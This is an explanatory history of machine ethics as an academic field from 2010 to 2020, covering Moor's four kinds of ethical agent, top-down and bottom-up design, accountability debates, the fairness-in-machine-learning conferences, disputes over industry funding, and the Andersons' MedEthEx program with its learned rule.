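# Machine ethics as an academic field, 2010 to 2020: the debates on accountability, opacity and moral agency

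## What is machine ethics, and what had been done before 2010?

Machine ethics is the field that aims to give machines ethical principles, or ways of finding them, to guide their own behaviour. Its researchers come mostly from moral philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI), and have also called it machine morality, artificial morality and computational ethics. The field took shape in the 2000s, as robots and software began to act for long stretches without a human operator. During the 2010s it grew into a research community, and a second community formed beside it to study how people and institutions should answer for the algorithms they use. Both communities talk about agency, responsibility and transparency, but they often mean different things by these words.

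### Ethics for machines and ethics for their users

In their 2011 essay collection *Machine Ethics*, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson define the field by distinguishing ethics for machines from ethics for people who use machines. Ethics for users is a branch of applied ethics that treats the machine as a tool, and a person is always responsible for using it properly. Ethics for machines puts an ethical principle, or a procedure for working one out, inside the machine, which then makes its own ethical decisions.

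The Andersons justify building ethics into machines by pointing to autonomy, by which they mean only that a machine does much of its work without human intervention once its designers have finished with it. A Roomba, for example, steers itself round the room, while an ordinary vacuum cleaner needs someone to steer it. There would be no point in owning a Roomba if a person had to approve its every move, and the same goes for machines that take over dangerous or unpleasant jobs. Any ethical safeguards these machines need therefore have to be built in.

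The Andersons' home-care robot is a more telling example than the Roomba, which faces few ethical dilemmas. The robot, shown in a demonstration video, did little more than set and give reminders. It asked a woman whether she had taken her medicine, told her to show her empty pillbox and lectured her on the importance of taking her medicine. A relative watched over the internet, and nothing in the video suggested that the woman knew. Later, when she had guests and sent the robot away, it replied "You don't love me anymore" and slunk off. The Andersons object that the robot was paternalistic towards a competent adult, exposed her to surveillance and invited her to expect affection from a machine that feels none.

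This is good evidence that even very simple machines raise ethical questions, but weaker evidence that the machine itself should reason about ethics, since a more thoughtful designer could have removed all of those faults in advance. The Andersons' view gets better support from the robot's promise, which they mention almost in passing, to remind the woman when her favourite programme was on. A promise can conflict with a more important duty, and a designer cannot list beforehand every way that might happen.

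### Where the field's borders run

*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) describes computer ethics as dealing with what people do with their computers, such as copying software or invading privacy. Machine ethics extends this to what the machines themselves do. The paper also distinguishes machine ethics from the philosophy of technology. Philosophers of technology had recently begun to make engineers aware of the values they build into their products without noticing. Machine ethics, on this account, goes further and tries to build the capacity for ethical decisions into the product.

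The term "robot ethics" has a less settled meaning. Many writers use it for the ethics of how people design, use and treat robots, which puts it on the users' side of the Andersons' contrast. But James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College and one of the founders of computer ethics, used it for machine ethics. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, said that he was not committed to any particular term and that he counted software as well as hardware among his "robots". Wendell Wallach, a scholar at Yale's bioethics centre, and the philosopher Colin Allen likewise list "roboethics" as another name for the field in their book, Wallach and Allen (2009), *Moral machines*.

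Authors disagree about what AI ethics means too. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson said that he and Susan Leigh Anderson saw little difference between AI ethics and machine ethics, except that AI ethics concentrates on the problems of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. This distinction is unusual. It is more useful to keep "AI ethics" for the wider study of moral questions that AI raises, including how people design, use and govern it, and "machine ethics" for the part that concerns the machine's own principles. For example, a rule that forbids a bank to use a biased credit model belongs to AI ethics in the wide sense, while a program that weighs a patient's wishes against her health belongs to machine ethics.

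### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

A cash machine that never cheats its customers behaves well, but nobody would say that it reasons about honesty. Moor classified cases like this in a typology that he published in 2006 and restated several times. His 2009 magazine essay, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, gives the following version.

- An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is the robot jockeys that ride racing camels in Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders.
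- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations in its design, usually as safety or security features. The cash machine belongs here: it checks the customer's funds, pays out the right sum and often limits the day's withdrawals.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, decide what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor imagines a robot that distributes aid after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina and decides whom to help first.
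- A full ethical agent does all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts that are about something). A normal adult human being is the standard case.

Moor thought research should aim for explicit agents, because implicit ones set the aim too low and full ones too high. Borrowing a distinction from Kant, he said that explicit agents act *from* ethics, while implicit agents act only *according to* it. The Andersons adopted the same aim for a practical reason. A machine that has an explicit principle can cite it when asked to justify its actions, and Susan Leigh Anderson argues that people will not accept a machine as ethical unless it can do this.

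Moor's four kinds of agent are defined by different criteria: consequences for "impact", internal workings for "implicit" and "explicit", and metaphysics for "full". A single machine can therefore belong to several kinds at once. Moor accepted this, and he conceded in 2007 that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be only one of degree. A neural network that has learned from examples to give good ethical answers is hard to classify, because it contains no written principle, yet its designers did not fix its answers one by one. Moor also named unethical versions of these agents. A home computer that a virus has turned into a sender of junk mail, for example, is an implicit *unethical* agent. The typology has lasted, and Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether its categories are useful to regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

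### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid methods

Moor's categories depend on what a machine can do, not on how it is built. He thought that a hand-written program, a trained neural network or simulated evolution might each produce an explicit agent. The field usually divides the strategies for building one into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, following Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), *Artificial morality*.

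Wallach (2007) explains in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* that in a top-down design, a general ethical theory defines the system's control architecture. The theory might be the golden rule, utilitarianism or Isaac Asimov's laws for robots. Under utilitarianism, the right action is the one that produces the most good overall, so the machine has to list the actions open to it, predict what each would do to everyone it affects, add up the benefits and harms, and choose the action with the best total. Predicting the effects is close to hopeless, because it requires vast knowledge of the world and of human psychology and because consequences have no natural end. In theories built on several duties, the duties conflict, so the designer needs a further rule for deciding between them. An advantage of top-down design is that anyone can read the principles the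 machine is supposed to follow.

In a bottom-up design, the system learns or evolves moral behavior instead of starting from an ethical theory. The builders can create an environment in which the system tries out actions and receives a reward for those that people judge morally good, much as a child learns. Or they can let many simple programs compete and copy themselves with small variations, in the hope that cooperation or fairness will emerge, as some evolutionary psychologists think it did among animals. Peter Danielson, a philosopher, had been running such simulations since the early 1990s. Wallach pointed out that learning and evolution are slow even on fast computers, and that it is unclear what goal to set for an evolving moral agent.

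Hybrid designs combine the two approaches. Wallach observed that engineers typically work this way already, analysing the task from above, assembling components from below, and adjusting. He added in his 2009 essay *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that neither rules nor learning would be enough without what he called supra-rational faculties, such as emotions, social skill and a body situated in the world. This was a guess about engineering that nobody could test at the time.

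Wallach also distinguished "operational morality", where the designers can foresee every situation and program the right response to each, from "functional morality", where the system has to assess a moral challenge for itself. This distinction is independent of the methods above. He based his case for the field on the claim that machines were moving into situations their designers could not fully foresee.

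### From a magazine article to a field

Machine ethics appeared in fiction before it was a research subject. In 1940 Asimov began writing stories about robots whose brains carry three laws: do not harm humans, obey them, and protect yourself, in that order of priority. The stories are mostly about how the laws go wrong. The science writer M. Mitchell Waldrop started from them in *A Question of Responsibility*, an article in *AI Magazine*. Waldrop (1987) argued that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it, and suggested that people might need "a theory and practice of machine ethics". The term seems to go back to him, but he did little more than suggest the idea, and the efforts that followed were few and scattered. At a workshop in Florida, Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, asked what the top-level instructions of a free-ranging robot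 should be. A couple of years later, Roger Clarke reviewed Asimov's laws for computer professionals, and Wallach reads his review as a warning that laws are a poor design strategy for moral robots.

Two texts from 2000 gave the subject more substance. In *Ethics for Machines*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2000) argued that technology had so far changed how easily people could do things, but not who was responsible for doing them. People had always been the only moral agents. He expected this to end because the behaviour of future machines would be partly unforeseen, emerging from the decisions of many designers and eventually of other machines. He thought a large bureaucracy already worked like that, since the rules determine what happens once an official has established the facts. Hall also expected machines to become more intelligent than people. He argued that special instructions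 to favour humans would then be useless, because a cleverer machine would find the loophole, and that machines would need a general ethics that was worth as much to them as to us.

In the same year Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser coined the phrase "artificial moral agent" for a machine that takes moral considerations into account when it acts. They also proposed a moral version of the Turing test. In one version, a judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with nothing to indicate which is which. The machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than chance. The three recognized that behaving no worse than people may be too low a standard.

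The Andersons and their colleague Chris Armen presented "Towards Machine Ethics" in 2004 at a workshop of the AAAI, the main American society for AI research. Michael Anderson later said that most people then regarded the idea as science fiction. He said the project set out to show that even unfinished autonomous systems can behave in ethically troubling ways, that a computer can represent and compute ethics, and that ethical principles can guide what a machine does. The 2021 interview introduces the Andersons as the originators of machine ethics, a description that fits the organised research programme better than the idea, which Waldrop, Gips, Danielson and Allen had already explored.

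Much of the organising happened at a symposium on machine ethics in the autumn of 2005. The report from AAAI (2005) contains nineteen papers and a preface. Moor, Allen, Wallach and Smit all contributed. The papers included a plan for a "Utilibot", a mobile robot run on utilitarian lines, and a proposal to use deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission. Others were critical, including one by the philosopher Steve Torrance. A special issue of the journal *IEEE Intelligent Systems* followed in 2006 and included Moor's typology.

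Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines*, published by Oxford University Press in 2009, gave the subject a book-length treatment. They called the software that then controlled autonomous systems "ethically blind" because it did no explicit moral reasoning. Allen (2010) explained in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* that they had wanted to know how to morally improve the kinds of machines engineers were already building, without first settling what morality is. He said that philosophers are drawn to hard cases, but that followers of quite different moral traditions agree it is wrong to stab the stranger in the next seat on the train. Wallach judged in 2009 that the field had so far been "largely a series of philosophical reflections peppered with a few experiments".

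### Moral agency, opacity and accountability

An incident that Allen and colleagues reported in 2006 brings together the ideas central to the later debates. Colin Allen drove from Texas to California and was near the Pacific before he tried to use a particular credit card. A petrol pump rejected it. The card company's central computer had flagged the account as suspicious because the card was being used almost 2,000 miles from home with no purchases along the way. Allen telephoned the company, and an employee listened to his story and removed the flag.

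A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong, so whether a computer can do wrong depends on whether it is one. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. A baby, for example, is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Philosophers have usually reserved moral agency for beings with consciousness and free will, though Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 for a definition that some artificial systems could meet. Allen, Wallach and Smit set aside whether machines can be moral agents and asked only how to make them act *as if* they were, so using the phrase "artificial moral agent" does not by itself commit someone to thinking that the machine is one.

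At the pump, Allen could not tell why the machine had refused him. This is an example of opacity, which means that the people a system affects, or even the people who made it, cannot tell how it reached an output. His case was mild, because someone at the company could look up the reason. Allen, Wallach and Smit described a deeper kind, in which hundreds of engineers at different firms work on parts of a large system, and no person or group may fully understand how the whole system will respond to something new.

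The telephone call introduced the idea of accountability, which means owing an explanation and justification of one's actions to someone who can pass judgement on them. Theorists of accountability call this person or body the forum. A customer on the telephone is a weak forum, and a court or a regulator is a strong one.

Being accountable differs from being morally responsible. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsibility", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* applies to computers. Liability concerns who caused a harm and who must pay for it, while capacity concerns whether someone could understand what the norms required, reason about it and control their conduct accordingly. Moral blame depends on such capacities, but owing an account need not. The head of a hospital may have to explain a fatal software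 error to an inspector even though she neither caused it nor could have known of it. A programmer who deliberately hides a fault that nobody ever finds is to blame for it but never answers to anyone. When a machine causes harm in a way that no person controlled or could foresee, a company may still owe an account even though nobody seems to deserve the blame. Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for this situation in 2004.

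## How did the research community grow and divide between 2010 and 2020?

At the start of the 2010s, machine ethics had produced little more than a symposium, a journal issue and a few books. Over the next ten years its researchers won a large military grant and began to meet more often. Meanwhile, a second community formed to study decisions that banks, employers and courts were making with the help of data. This second group grew faster and drew most of the public attention.

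### Two essay collections and a symposium

Cambridge University Press published the Andersons' collection *Machine Ethics* in 2011, six years after the symposium from which it grew. The book has more than 500 pages in five parts, which cover the nature of the field, its importance, its issues, approaches to building ethical machines, and visions for the future. That December, Lin (2011) announced another collection, *Robot Ethics*, in *Robot ethics book released by MIT Press*. This second book was mostly about the people who make and use robots, rather than ethics for the machines themselves. It dealt largely with the social effects of robots and included a chapter on privacy.

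The symposium "The Machine Question" took place in July 2012, at a congress in Birmingham that marked the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. The proceedings, which Gunkel, Bryson and Torrance (2012) edited under the title *The Machine Question*, contain thirteen papers and four posters. The Andersons gave a keynote talk, but the organisers were less interested in how to build an ethical machine than in what kind of thing it would be. They asked whether a machine could be a moral agent or a moral patient, and what moral claim it might have on people. Two of them disagreed about the answer. David Gunkel, a communication scholar, called his paper "A Vindication of the Rights of Machines", and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called hers "Patiency Is Not a Virtue". (They had been neighbours in a cheap Chicago apartment building in 1986, when Bryson lent Gunkel a laundry token.)

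Research on what people owe to machines later grew into a separate literature. In *The History of AI Rights Research*, Harris (2022) found that researchers in this area often seemed unaware of colleagues with overlapping interests.

### The Navy's grant and the Dagstuhl seminar

In May 2014 the US Office of Naval Research announced that it would pay university researchers to study moral reasoning in robots. A team from Tufts, Brown, Yale, Georgetown and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute received $7.5 million over five years, according to Tucker (2014) in *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals*. Paul Bello, who directed the office's cognitive science programme, told Tucker that even an unarmed robot might have to decide whom to evacuate first after a disaster. He expected most uses to be in rescue and medicine, but would not rule out the battlefield. The roboticist Noel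 Sharkey feared that the military would extend the work to weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill.

The team described its goal as "moral competence". The psychologist Bertram Malle explained in an interview published by Brown University (2014) that a morally competent robot would know the norms of the community it works in, guide its behaviour by them, notice when others break them, and have the vocabulary to justify its actions or apologise. Malle's laboratory would study how these abilities work in people, the computer scientists would try to build them into a robot, and the team would then test whether people trusted the robot's judgements.

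The project's page at Tufts University, *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots*, describes a layered design. The lowest and fastest layer only flags a situation as ethically charged. The next reasons by deduction and analogy, and the layers above it use slower and more expressive logics. The robot was also supposed to justify its choices with arguments in English. This was top-down design in the sense of the previous section, but the project also had a psychology laboratory, and some of its best-received work was on how people judge robots. A 2015 paper, for example, reported that people apply different moral norms to robots than to other people, and won an award at the main conference on human-robot interaction.

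Two years after the grant, from 29 May to 3 June 2016, twenty-six researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts small seminars in computer science. They included Moor, both Andersons and Andreas Matthias, who had coined the term "responsibility gap". According to the organisers' summary, *Engineering Moral Agents*, the participants compared top-down rules with bottom-up training. They saw a clear advantage in rules, because a computer scientist can use formal verification, a kind of mathematical proof, to check that rule-based reasoning works as intended. A trained system would have to finish learning before its release, so that what it had learned could be tested. The participants also wanted a database of moral dilemmas for testing such systems.

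The organisers admitted that the machine-learning community was "severely under-represented". This was a serious gap in 2016, because learned systems were spreading through commercial software and AlphaGo, a program built on neural networks, had beaten one of the world's best Go players that March. Machine ethicists had a principled reason to avoid such systems. In their 2021 interview, Anderson and colleagues discussed deep-learning systems that are black boxes built from unvetted data, and Michael Anderson said it was difficult to see how anyone could guarantee that they would behave ethically. But companies were putting these systems to use, and other people had started to worry about them.

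### From robots to decisions made from data

Machine-learning researchers had already started their own ethics meeting, a one-day workshop held in Montreal on 12 December 2014 during NIPS (now NeurIPS), the leading machine-learning conference. In *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, the organisers, Hardt and Barocas, pointed to growing anxiety about the use of machine learning in commerce, employment, healthcare, education and policing. They also cited a review ordered by President Obama that year, which warned that big data could cause harms beyond the loss of privacy, including discrimination.

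Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had left a job at an internet company in 2011 to study these questions, attended the workshop. In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog mathbabe, she was delighted that it was happening at all. As far as she knew, nobody else had been thinking about the subject when she started.

Several things drew researchers from robots to data. Most obviously, data-driven systems were already in use. The home-care robot that reminded a woman to take her pills was a demonstration, while lenders had scored borrowers by statistical formula for decades and employers were starting to sort applicants by machine. People were also finding easily understood examples of bias. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that searching the web for a name more common among Black Americans was more likely to bring up an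 advertisement suggesting that the person had an arrest record. By 2017 the organisers of a spin-off meeting in Perth, the *Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency on the Web*, could list biases in search advertising, image recognition, pricing and delivery services. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica brought the subject to a much larger public when they accused COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, of bias against Black defendants.

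The way these harms arise also made machine ethics look like the wrong tool. If a firm trains a program on past hiring decisions in which managers turned women away, the program will learn to give women low scores, although nobody wrote a rule to do so. Deleting the applicant's sex from the data does not solve the problem, because other details correlate with it. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool because it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". The fault lies in the data and in the decision to rely on them, and the program faces no moral dilemma that a better principle could help resolve.

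Finally, discrimination was something computer scientists could measure. American law already forbade it in hiring and lending, and federal guidelines from 1978 supplied a rule of thumb. Officials generally see evidence of adverse impact when an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. A firm that hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants has a ratio of 0.6, well below the threshold of 0.8.

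Moritz Hardt, one of the workshop's organisers, had also written "Fairness Through Awareness" (2012) with Cynthia Dwork and three other colleagues. The paper proposed a more general definition, under which a program is fair if it treats similar people similarly. Let *d*(*x*, *y*) measure how different two people *x* and *y* are for the task at hand, and let *D* measure the difference between the probabilities of each outcome that the program *M* gives them. The program is fair if *D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) for every pair. Most of the moral difficulty lies in choosing *d*, since somebody has to decide which differences between two loan applicants matter. But the definition turns a complaint about injustice into a constraint that an engineer can add to a program, and this made the subject respectable at a machine-learning conference.

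### Two new conferences in February 2018

The Montreal workshop became an annual event. In its call for the fifth, held in Stockholm in July 2018, FAT/ML (2018) addressed a "growing community" that now included policymakers. By then the workshops had led to a full conference, FAT*, which first met at New York University on 23 and 24 February 2018. The asterisk is a computing wildcard that matches any ending, and it covered the workshops on fairness in machine learning, on the web and in recommender systems. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, took on the conference in 2019, and the organisers later renamed it FAccT.

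"Gender Shades", a paper from the first meeting, shows what the new community did well. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs' error rates were as high as 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, and never above 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru could show that something was wrong without knowing how the programs worked or settling any question about moral agency.

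Earlier that month AIES, the conference on AI, ethics and society, had held its first meeting, in New Orleans. The ACM ran it jointly with the AAAI, which had previously held workshops under the same name. Here the two communities did share a programme. AIES's *Accepted Papers* includes a formalisation of one of Kant's principles, an essay on Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents, a policy proposal for self-driving cars, and a method for finding news posts that people on both sides of American politics would accept. The Navy-funded group at Tufts also presented work there.

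The following year the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, an engineering journal, published a special issue on machine ethics. In their editorial, Winfield, Michael and colleagues (2019) described machine ethics as the smaller branch of AI ethics and the branch about human conduct as "by far the largest". Even in this issue, which had "Machine Ethics" in its title, only three of the seven research papers were about machines that apply ethical principles of their own (*Special Issue IEEE*, 2019). The other four covered the IEEE's ethics programme, a quarrel over fan fiction, the design of a swallowable medical capsule, and a survey of 124 engineers about privacy and security.

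### The guidelines of 2016 to 2019

The larger branch grew partly because governments and companies had started writing principles for it. Winfield and colleagues counted seven sets of principles published in 2017. One was the Asilomar list, which came out of a California meeting held by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced technology. Winfield and colleagues also noted that more than twenty countries and groups of countries had announced national AI plans since Canada published the first in early 2017.

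Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, who worked on health ethics at ETH Zurich, made the best-known count. "The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines" (2019) identified 84 documents, 88 per cent of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third, while no African or South American country had produced one independently of an international body. The search covered only English and four other European languages, which may explain some of this imbalance.

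They then sorted the contents into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency came up in 73, justice and fairness in 68, the avoidance of harm and responsibility in 60 each, privacy in 47, human dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6. Even documents that shared a principle differed over what it meant, why it mattered and who had to act on it. For one organisation, transparency might mean publishing source code, and for another, explaining a decision to a customer.

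In 2019, the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt questioned whether such lists of AI principles would change much. Many of them resembled the principles of medical ethics, he argued, but AI developers lack doctors' shared aim, the patient's health, and their profession's long history of working out what its duties require in practice. Doctors who ignore those duties can also lose the right to practise, while software developers who ignore a company's AI principles usually risk no comparable penalty.

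### The dispute over company money

Other critics thought the weakness was deliberate and accused companies of "ethics washing", or talking about ethics to put off regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge as a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, which published its guidelines in April 2019. He complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists, and that under pressure from industry it had dropped its "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, went further that December, arguing in *The Intercept* that the technology industry had promoted the whole idea of "ethical AI" to avoid legally enforceable restrictions.

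Companies also funded research. In January 2019 Facebook announced $7.5 million over five years for an institute for ethics in AI at the Technical University of Munich. Two months later Amazon and the US National Science Foundation each pledged up to $10 million for research on fairness in AI. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler objected in *Nature* that industry should not fund, and so help to shape, the research that ought to hold it in check. In 2020 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the industry's behaviour with that of tobacco companies. Among the computer scientists at four leading universities whose funding they could trace, more than half had taken money from large technology companies.

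The National Science Foundation replied that Amazon would have no part in choosing which proposals to fund. This addresses interference in particular grants but not Benkler's larger worry, because a sponsor can affect which questions researchers ask without ever seeing a proposal. Jobin and her colleagues found that public agencies wrote almost as many guidelines as companies did, which counts against the idea that guidelines were simply a corporate product. Even Metzinger, despite his complaints, thought the European guidelines were the best available at the time.

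Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, defended ethics on more philosophical grounds at FAT* in 2020. She accepted that companies misuse the language of ethics, but she thought many critics had resorted to "ethics bashing", treating moral philosophy as nothing more than self-regulation. Philosophers can also ask whether a company should build a product at all, which doesn't help a company that only wants good publicity.

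Timnit Gebru's career supplies evidence for both sides of the debate over company money. She worked at Microsoft when she and Buolamwini published "Gender Shades", which criticised three programs, including one of Microsoft's. She then moved to Google, where in 2020 managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take the names of Google's employees off it. She left that December. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. In March 2021 the FAccT conference suspended Google's sponsorship. Company money was widespread, and this case shows how an employer can try to suppress an unwelcome paper. Nobody has shown how often such money altered research conclusions, and the cases in which researchers quietly avoided a subject would be the hardest to find.

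Machine ethics attracted less of this criticism, but it had funders with their own interests. These funders included the US Navy and the Swiss defence department, which partly funded the field's most thorough survey.

### A "polycentric oligarchy"

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 49 papers that described ethical machines in enough detail to build them. The team found no benchmarks, few data sets and no agreement about what a correct output would be. To interpret these findings, they used a scheme for comparing research fields that the British sociologist Richard Whitley proposed in 1984. Whitley thought that scientists compete for a reputation among their colleagues, and that fields differ in how uncertain the work is and how much researchers depend on one another. He divided both uncertainty and dependence into two types.

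| Whitley's dimension | What it measures | Rating by Tolmeijer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Technical task uncertainty | How far methods vary, and how open the results are to different readings | High: methods and interpretations vary unpredictably |
| Strategic task uncertainty | How far researchers disagree about which problems matter | High: some value theory and others implementation, and they favour different ethical theories |
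| Strategic dependence | How far researchers must persuade colleagues that their problem and approach are important | High: with so much in dispute, they rely on peers for validation |
| Functional dependence | How far researchers must use one another's results, methods and equipment | Medium: anyone with a computer can contribute, but has to build on others' results |

Tolmeijer and colleagues suggested that machine ethics was a "polycentric oligarchy", one of the types of field that Whitley thought could last. In such a field, several independent clusters of scholars each confirm their own assumptions and seldom talk to one another. The team identified one cluster that studies norms in groups of software agents, one that translates ethical theories into logic, and one that uses modern machine learning. Clusters that do not talk will not settle on common tests, so the team recommended more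 standardisation and more exchange between them.

The claim that the field was disunited is convincing. Researchers did not use even basic terms consistently. In their 2019 editorial, Winfield and colleagues credited Allen with the terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" but swapped their meanings, using "top-down" for training a machine and "bottom-up" for constraining it with rules.

The name "polycentric oligarchy" fits less well. Whitley used it for fields, such as British social anthropology, in which researchers depend heavily on the approval of a few leaders who control jobs and publication within their own schools. Tolmeijer and colleagues inferred this kind of dependence from the amount of disagreement in machine ethics, but the two uncertainty ratings already measure disagreement. A machine ethicist who didn't win the logicians' approval could send the same paper to a philosophy journal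 or a robotics conference. Whitley used "fragmented adhocracy" for fields, such as management studies, that are just as uncertain but aren't controlled by such leaders. Machine ethics seems to fit that type at least as well.

Tolmeijer and colleagues identified the clusters only "at first glance", giving two or three papers as examples of each, and some researchers worked across clusters. Logicians, roboticists and the Andersons all spent the same week at Dagstuhl in 2016. Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems was also there, and in the 2019 special issue he and the Andersons described a care robot that used an ethical principle learned from examples. A wider gap separated all of these people from the machine-learning researchers who went to FAT*.

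## What ethical machines did researchers build, and how were they tested?

Machine ethicists built few machines, although they made many arguments. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two earlier projects that had given a physical robot moral principles, one by the Andersons and one by the Bristol roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues. The Andersons' robot applied a rule that a computer had learned from ethicists' judgements, while Winfield's simulated what would happen to those around it. In a much larger project, researchers asked millions of internet users what a self-driving car should do.

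### A medical adviser trained on four cases

The Andersons started with a program called Jeremy, which did the "moral arithmetic" of the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how it works. The user lists everyone an action would affect and estimates how much pleasure or displeasure it would bring each of them, from +2 to −2, and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds the results and recommends the action with the highest total. An action that is very likely to please one person a little (0.8 × 1) and somewhat likely to upset another badly (0.5 × −2) scores −0.2. The team thought that a machine could do this calculation at least as well as a person, but that most ethicists would reject the theory because it could permit killing one person to save five.

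The MedEthEx team preferred the view of W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who held that we have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that any of them can give way to a stronger one. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case. The team built MedEthEx to learn a rule for making that decision from examples.

MedEthEx handles a single dilemma. When a competent adult patient refuses a recommended treatment, the doctor must either accept his decision or try again to change his mind. An ethicist scores both options on three duties. Scores for avoiding harm and doing good each range from −2 (a serious violation) to +2. Respect for autonomy has only three values in this dilemma: −1 for trying again, +2 for accepting a fully autonomous decision, and +1 for accepting one that is not fully autonomous, perhaps because the patient is misinformed,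 in pain or under pressure from his family.

The team trained the program on four cases. The scores below are in the order harm, good, autonomy.

| Case | Accept | Try again | Ethicists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| For religious reasons, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would probably save his life | −2, −2, +2 | +2, +2, −1 | Accept |
| A patient believes false rumours about a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a passing virus | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | Accept |
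| A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he is healthy | −1, −1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 | Try again |
| A depressed patient refuses simple surgery on a facial growth that has ruined his social life | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +2, −1 | Try again |

The program compares the two options by subtracting one's scores from the other's. For the religious patient, the scores for accepting minus the scores for trying again are −4 for harm, −4 for good and +3 for autonomy. The program learns that the first option, here accepting, is preferable with these differences but not with the reverse (+4, +4, −3).

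The learning method, inductive logic programming, searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. It begins with a rule so general that every option beats every other, and narrows it until it covers all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. Let Δ*h*, Δ*g* and Δ*a* be the differences in harm, good and autonomy. MedEthEx learned that one option is better than another if at least one of these conditions holds:

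- Δ*a* ≥ 3
- Δ*h* ≥ −1, Δ*g* ≥ −3 and Δ*a* ≥ −1
- Δ*h* ≥ 1 and Δ*a* ≥ −2
- Δ*g* ≥ 3 and Δ*a* ≥ −2

The religious patient's case meets the top condition, so the doctor should accept his refusal even though he will probably die. Under the full rule, a doctor should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a great benefit.

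A simpler program might have given each duty a fixed weight and added up the scores. Anderson and colleagues said that weights could not capture how the duties relate, and two of their cases prove it. If the weights are *h*, *g* and *a*, all positive, the antibiotic case requires 3*a* > 4*h* + 4*g*. The chemotherapy case requires 2*h* + 2*g* > 2*a*, or equivalently 4*h* + 4*g* > 4*a*, so no positive weights satisfy both.

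The rule also gave the right answer in cases that had not been used in training. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson describe a milder version of the religious patient's refusal, where severe complications are unlikely. Accepting the refusal now scores −1, −1 and +2, and trying again scores +1, +1 and −1. The autonomy scores, listed last, still differ by 3, so under the rule the doctor should accept. The Andersons left 14 of the 18 possible cases out of the training and report that the rule was right about all 14. They believed that nobody had stated this rule before.

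The program's score of 14 out of 14 is less impressive than it sounds. The 18 possible cases combine three levels of harm, three levels of benefit, and a decision that either is or isn't fully autonomous. The right answer is always to accept a fully autonomous decision, so a single training case determines the answer to all nine cases of that kind. A person could work out all 18 answers by hand in a few minutes. The test was also not independent, because the right answers came from a book on medical decisions and from the project's own ethicist. The scores given to the program already include the difficult judgement of whether a frightened patient's refusal is really his own. The program's main merit is that its rule is short enough for a doctor to read and challenge.

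The Andersons then used the rule in EthEl, a program that reminds patients to take their medicine and decides when to report a refusal. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. As the hours pass, the score for staying silent gets worse, until telling the doctor becomes the better choice under the rule. In 2010 the Andersons ran the program on Nao, a small humanoid robot.

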